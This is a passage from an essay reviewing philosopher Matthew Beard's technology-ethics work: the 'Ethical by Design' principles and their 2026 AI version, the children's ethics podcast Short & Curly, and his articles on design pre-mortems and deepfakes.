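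Equal accuracy doesn't have this problem. A tool that was right about 70% of reoffenders and 70% of non-reoffenders would be 70% accurate in both groups, with identical error rates. But it would no longer have equal predictive value. In group A, 70% of the people it flagged would reoffend, but in group B only 37% (14 out of 38) would.

Beard and Longstaff therefore name the wrong pair, but they are right that designers have to choose between kinds of fairness. Their principle, "treat like cases alike", doesn't settle which kind to choose, because it could mean that two people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, or that two people who wouldn't reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Abandoning the software wouldn't avoid the choice, because the same arithmetic applies to a judge's predictions of reoffending.

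They do ask whether a less unfair system would be an acceptable improvement on an unfair manual one. They cite an Australian inquiry that found inconsistent sentencing by human judges, and a study in which human assessors slightly outperformed the algorithm. They propose checking the data for close stand-ins for race, testing the results for bias, and, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court recommended, telling judges the limits of each score. These measures would help a court see what the tool is doing, but not decide which errors to prefer.

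### What the report takes from military ethics

Under "net benefit", Beard and Longstaff reuse double effect, the doctrine that Beard had applied to soldiers at a checkpoint. Designers may accept an unavoidable harm if they meet five conditions:

- They intend only the good outcomes.
- The good outweighs the harm.
- The harm is not the means to the good.
- The means they choose are not wrong in themselves.
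- They have reduced the harm as far as they can without undermining the good.

The last condition resembles Walzer's demand that soldiers accept extra danger to spare civilians. The condition about means may be the hardest for technology companies to meet. A firm whose service depends on massive invasions of privacy fails it, however useful the service is.

Double effect is less helpful for research that other people might misuse. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed all the mice in nine days and was unusually resistant to vaccination. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so publishing the method might help somebody make a biological weapon. The scientists would not intend that or use it as a means to their goal, so people have to judge for themselves whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

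The report closes with another example from war. In Vietnam, a young marine who had seen many friends die was pointing his rifle at a woman's head. His officer said only, "Marines don't do that," rather than reciting military law, and the marine stepped back and lowered his weapon. Beard and Longstaff conclude that designers also need an education that forms their character, so that they do the right thing when no rule or manager can make them. They expect designers without this education to ignore any framework, including the report's own, when it becomes inconvenient.

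It is a good story, but it also supports the situationist objection to virtue ethics, since the marine stopped because an officer was standing next to him. The officer could also appeal to a long tradition that the marine had trained in, and software designers have no comparable tradition. Where technology companies have a shared identity, it may be the wrong one. Beard and Longstaff quote an internal Facebook memo, written as a provocation, in which an executive called anything that connects more people "de facto good", even if someone dies in an attack that terrorists planned on the site. Beard's earlier worry about warriors' codes of honour also applies here.

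### Delay, conflict and enforcement

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way" of scientific progress. As Beard and Longstaff present his argument, people die when a life-saving technology is delayed, even for ethical reasons. They accept that delay has a moral downside, but reply that once a technology exists, people have lost one of their best protections against it, so designers should think about ethics from the start.

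That works well when early thought prevents a mistake without slowing anything down, but not when caution takes time. For cases like mousepox, Beard and Longstaff suggest that researchers might have to know that an antidote is at least possible before they release a new organism, and they admit this would postpone the benefits. They don't say how to decide when a delay is too long. Pinker's point is therefore still a reason to count the people who would die waiting, but not a reason to skip the question.

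In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, Stephen Cave, who directs an AI research centre at Cambridge, argues that ethical principles in general are vague, conflict in practice and largely postpone the real debate. Interviews for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) also revealed tensions and trade-offs within a different set of eight principles.

Beard and Longstaff partly answer this by ranking some of their principles. Net benefit and effectiveness never justify breaking the others, and no amount of convenience outweighs something valuable in itself. But they also say that a single feature that fails the requirements makes the whole product ethically unsatisfactory. Taken literally, this would rule out any product for which two principles conflict. Their willingness to consider an imperfect COMPAS suggests that they wouldn't always follow this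 rule.

To enforce the principles, Beard and Longstaff propose that designers produce evidence of how a product meets each one, that an independent assessor check it, and that approved products carry a mark when they go on sale. Designers who think a principle doesn't apply would have to explain why and say what they did instead. Beard and Longstaff deliberately leave out detailed rules because they fear that designers would merely comply with them. They also let governments decide which principles should be compulsory. Without detailed rules, much would depend on the assessor's judgment. An assessor could measure both of COMPAS's error rates, for example, but would need some further standard to pass or fail it.

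### The 2026 version for AI

On 11 May 2026 the Centre published a version for AI by Aubrey Blanche, its director of ethical advisory and strategic partnerships. According to The Ethics Centre's *Ethical By Design* (2026), she had spent more than 13 years in multinational technology companies. The new version again has eight principles, each now with practical actions. The Centre describes the core principles as unchanged, in that technology must still respect human dignity, anticipate harm and serve a genuine purpose. "Ought before can" is still the central question.

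Most of the changes are to what the principles cover. The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026) lists the environmental harm of training and running AI models, the hidden work of the people who label data and moderate content, and the risks of synthetic media such as deepfakes. Some of this extends the 2018 report, which counted the state of the environment among the benefits and harms to weigh and objected to reCaptcha over unseen labour.

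The Centre also says that AI systems produce outputs their designers do not intend and cannot fully explain, so accountability "doesn't resolve cleanly". This is relevant to the 2018 exception for unforeseeable effects, but an unintended output can still be foreseeable. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to lawyers should by now expect it to invent some legal precedents, even though nobody can predict which ones.

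The Ethics Centre says in *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), its media release for the new version, that it will base its advice to organisations adopting AI on the framework. That should get the principles used, though a consultant paid by the company it advises is not the independent assessor that Beard and Longstaff proposed.

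## Explaining ethics to children and the public

Beard and Longstaff thought designers needed both a list of principles and an education that forms character. By the time they wrote that, Beard had spent more than two years trying something similar with children on *Short & Curly*. radioinfo's *The Short and Curly podcast is back* dates the show's launch to April 2016, but Common Sense Media, an American reviewer of children's entertainment, gives 24 March, and at least one episode carries that date.

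### Inside *Short & Curly*

The ABC first made the show for children aged 7 to 12 and now recommends it for 8 to 12. Its hosts are Carl Smith, who came from the ABC's children's channel, and Molly Daniels, an actor. In each episode of about twenty minutes, they get into a silly situation that raises a moral question. In one, they are lost at sea with Beard without food and must decide whether they may eat each other. A panel of schoolchildren called the Brains Trust, often about six pupils from one school, gives its opinions. The hosts also stop at "thinking questions", where listeners pause the show and argue with whoever is in the room. In *Your kids favourite ethics podcast drops a new season*, Beard explains the pauses by calling ethics "a team sport".

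On ABC's *Short & Curly*, Smith and Daniels work the problem out as a child might, and Beard comes in to help. One reviewer on the show's Apple Podcasts page complained that Beard appears only a few times, for "a minute or 2", and asked whether this was fair if all three put in the same effort. But a small part suits the format, because children might stop arguing if a philosopher stayed to tell them who was right.

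Technology was a subject from the start. ABC's *Can you trust a robot?* (2016) is, according to its summary, partly about whether people can trust driverless cars to make snap decisions when something goes wrong on the road. It also covers how people can be sure that what a human-like robot tells them is real. The guest, Gerard Waldron, had run Australia's first trial of a driverless car on a public road, and he didn't think his granddaughter would ever need to learn to drive. His confidence is relevant only to the cars' safety, so a listener could sensibly trust a driverless car without trusting what a robot says.

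In December 2025, after Beard had left, the ABC returned to driverless cars with a three-minute episode on whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the car itself is at fault if something goes wrong. Beard and Longstaff had ruled out blaming the car, but the episode included it as an option for children to consider.

*Who wants a virtual life?*, from December 2016, illustrates how an episode sets up a disagreement. mypodcastdata's *Explore every episode of the podcast Short & Curly* reproduces the ABC's description, in which listeners imagine a machine that connects to the brain, feels completely real and offers the life they have always wanted. They could climb one of the world's tallest mountains, make great friends and program in some challenges to keep life interesting, but none of it would be real. Molly likes the idea but isn't sure about leaving her dogs behind. Listeners then have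 to work out what they want from life and whether the machine could supply it.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick invented this thought experiment in 1974. He expected most people to refuse the machine, and concluded that they must care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. That is a problem for any utilitarian who thinks only happiness matters. Molly's hesitation illustrates the problem well, since the machine could presumably give her simulated dogs that seemed just as affectionate. If she would still rather stay, she must care about her actual dogs. A sceptical ten-year-old who has never heard of Nozick might answer that Molly is just used to the life she has. The child could test that by asking whether Molly would leave her present life if it turned out to be the simulation.

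Other episodes are close to Beard's work for adults. The hosts have asked whether parents should put GPS trackers on children and whether a child would accept one, a question about the child's self-determination. In 2016 they asked when small changes to a celebrity's photograph turn it into a lie.

For Christmas 2023, each presenter chose an old episode, and Beard picked *Is Santa Claus a bad person?*, which is about being watched all day and then rewarded or punished. The topic suits a virtue ethicist, because a child who behaves well only to get presents hasn't yet learned to be good.

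Beard and Kyla Slaven, a producer of the podcast, also wrote *The Short & Curly Guide to Life*, a book of twelve chapters, each on one issue, such as lying, promises, bravery or integrity. In a journal review of the book, Rogers (2020) describes the chapters as "field research reports" by characters from the Brains Trust, so the children in the book investigate the questions themselves. Rogers was already playing the podcast to his sons, aged seven and eight, on the drive to school, where they argued heatedly about whom to save from a fire while he led the discussion. Beard wants families to use the show this way, though Rogers teaches high-school philosophy and few parents have that background.

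Beard left the ABC's *Short & Curly* in 2025. On 1 April, the show said goodbye to him, "hopefully not forever", in a nine-minute episode made of old clips. Another episode released that day, *Matt's big news: How to give up something you love*, is about whether people try to do too much. The ABC doesn't give a reason for his departure in its episode descriptions, though the topic suggests that he wanted fewer commitments. By 30 September, the descriptions listed Gordon-Smith as the show's philosopher.

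### Advice for designers

The Australasian Association of Philosophy gave Beard its media prize in 2016. Over the next few years, much of his public work for adults was about technology. In 2019 he spoke in Las Vegas at the annual conference of Atlassian, an Australian software company. He presented the principles from "Ethical by Design" and used the phone game Pokémon Go to show how designers cause harm without meaning to. He discussed the game again in an article that Atlassian published the same year.

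Beard (2019), in *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, argues that anyone who thinks their product raises no ethical issues has missed something. Pokémon Go, which sends players into real streets to catch imaginary creatures, looks harmless. *Short & Curly* had already covered it in 2016, when the hosts asked children whether they were playing the game or the game was playing them. Beard gives designers a longer list of problems. The game distracted drivers, drew players to dangerous places, used sites without asking their owners, and left out rural neighbourhoods. A poison-gas creature appeared in the Holocaust museum in Washington. These problems could arise without anyone intending them, but a team could have foreseen many of them by asking who else uses the places on the map.

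The principles tell designers to anticipate every possible use of a product, which is a lot to ask of anyone. The article adds some practical ways to start:

- Hold an ethical "pre-mortem" before the launch. The team imagines that the product has failed for ethical reasons and works backwards to the causes. Beard borrows a set of questions from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, including why the team would fail to act.
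- Ask the "Death Star question". In a *Star Wars* novel, the Empire builds its planet-destroying weapon by splitting the work among experts who can't see the whole. Beard wants each worker to ask what they are really helping to build.
- Get a "red team", a group whose job is to find fault, to attack the finished design. Its members should also ask whether the company should have taken on the project at all.
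- Work out how somebody without instructions would use the product. If the privacy settings are hard to find, users may infer that they aren't supposed to change them.
- Be ready to defend the trade-offs in public, including who will have trouble using the product and why it is still worth releasing.

The Death Star question is the most useful addition. Beard and Longstaff had already warned that members of small teams leave the ethics to one another, and the question gives a junior engineer a way to respond. The red team may come too late, because by the time there is a finished design to attack, the company has spent its money and abandoning the product would be expensive. A pre-mortem is cheaper, although the people holding it want the product to succeed.

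Beard also appeals to designers' pride in their work, telling them that a product can't be great unless it is good. His own example, Pokémon Go, makes this harder to believe, because he calls it a business success worth billions of dollars, which made it already great by the measure many companies use. His better argument is that companies shouldn't take up ethics to make money or attract staff, because they will drop it once they find a more effective way to do either.

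Beard ends the article by arguing against self-regulation in the software industry. He says much of the industry's talk about ethics has an anti-regulation flavour, since companies hope that good behaviour will let them regulate themselves. He argues that ethics can improve people's judgement, but the least powerful person in the room also needs law to rely on. He suggests asking any company that claims to take ethics seriously whether it would accept outside restraint, and whether it would sack its best performer for bad conduct. "Ethical by Design" had left it to governments to decide which principles to make compulsory, but in this article Beard is much firmer that companies can't be left to police themselves.

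### Why make deepfakes at all?

Beard (2019) wrote about deepfakes, a technology he thought nobody should have developed, in *To fix the problem of deepfakes we must treat the cause*, first published in The Guardian. Deepfakes are videos or recordings in which AI software has replaced someone's face or voice. They became notorious when a Reddit user put film stars' faces into pornography. By December 2019, American politicians were worried about the coming election, and a congressional committee had asked Facebook, Twitter and Google what they planned to do.

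Beard thought this was a fair question but too narrow. Platforms had removed pornographic deepfakes and built tools to detect them, but people find ways around each new tool. He also mentioned a video of the politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her seem drunk. Twitter left it up, YouTube removed it, and Facebook showed it to fewer people. This example supports him more than he said, because a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't have helped. The video needed no sophisticated AI, and the companies disagreed about what to do with it.

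His larger complaint is that people keep looking for a technical fix to a problem that technical thinking caused. In "Ethical by Design", Beard and Longstaff had called design a kind of promise to solve a user's problem. In the Guardian article, the promise is the more seductive one that technology will bend the world to our will. A deepfake lets its maker move another person's face and body like a puppet's, with the weak excuse that nobody got hurt in the making. Beard therefore wants people to ask why anyone thought deepfakes were a good idea, as well as how to stop them.

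This applies "ought before can" to a technology already in use. The principles are for designers, but here Beard says politicians and citizens need some moral philosophy too, because they are still addicted to what technology promises even as they criticise it.

The question "Why did anyone make this?" works very well on DeepNude, an app that made realistic fake nudes from photographs of clothed women. Its creator withdrew it, saying people were too likely to misuse it, and Beard reasonably wonders what the proper use would have been. He calls this "the conscience of hindsight". The question works less well on the underlying methods, because it has several answers, some of them good. Researchers developed ways to generate images for many reasons, and film-makers can use face replacement to dub actors or to hide the identity of a witness in danger. Beard's claim that deepfake software does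 more harm than good may still be right, but his article doesn't weigh those uses, which he would have to do to show it.

The question also doesn't help a woman whose face is already in one of these videos, and Beard accepts that she needs legal standards and regulation now.

### Little on AI since 2022

Beard appears to have published almost nothing since 2022 on chatbots, generative AI or AI at work, and nothing on superintelligence or catastrophic risk. His latest dated technology article seems to be *Who's to blame for Facebook's news ban?*, from 25 February 2021. The Ethics Centre reproduces part of it on its *Big Thinker* page about another philosopher. Beard was at Cranlana soon afterwards, and he may well discuss AI with executives there in private. The version of "Ethical by Design" for AI is Blanche's work, so it isn't evidence of Beard's views.

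In a September 2024 episode of *Short & Curly*, when Beard was still the show's philosopher, Molly and Carl test a device for translating whale calls. They wonder whether they and the whales would truly understand each other even if it worked. People ask a similar question about chatbots, but inferring a position on AI from an episode about whales would be guesswork.

### Does being playful blunt the criticism?

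The best argument for this kind of public philosophy is that people get better at moral reasoning by doing it. In The Ethics Centre's *5 lessons I've learnt from teaching primary ethics*, a volunteer who teaches ethics in primary schools recalls that the children were at first eager to have their turn and get the answer right. Two years later they listened to each other, and some changed their minds. But this is one teacher's impression, and some of the change may have come from the children growing older.

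Controlled trials are less encouraging. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation funded a trial of Philosophy for Children, a programme of classroom discussion, in 48 primary schools. The evaluators reported in 2015 that pupils had made about two months' extra progress in reading and maths. A larger trial, published in 2021, found no gain in reading. The later result means that nobody should promise parents better marks, but it doesn't show that the discussions were useless, because reading scores are an odd way to measure moral reasoning. A podcast also gives children much less practice than regular lessons with a trained teacher, unless the family pauses it to talk.

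An open question can also let people avoid a difficult subject. In a 2024 episode, a village of elves owes its prosperity to a magical gemstone that their ancestors stole from fairies hundreds of years ago, and the fairies want it back. Australian children could easily connect this to the land that colonists took from Aboriginal people, but they don't have to. The show is sometimes more direct. A 2019 episode describes how the public pool in Moree, a country town in New South Wales, excluded people until the 1960s just because they were Aboriginal. Listeners have to explain why discrimination is bad, which is harder than agreeing that it is. The fairy tale probably leads to a freer discussion, but the history teaches children more about what happened in their own country.

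A speaker hosted by a company may be too polite to it. Atlassian evidently didn't stop Beard from criticising the industry, since it published an article saying that self-regulation isn't enough. But his choice of example is safer. He complains that people in technology readily admit that somebody else has a problem with ethics, yet his longest case study is about another company's game, and he doesn't examine any Atlassian product. The exercises, such as the pre-mortem, partly make up for this because readers have to try them on their own work, though a team can still find something alarming and launch anyway.
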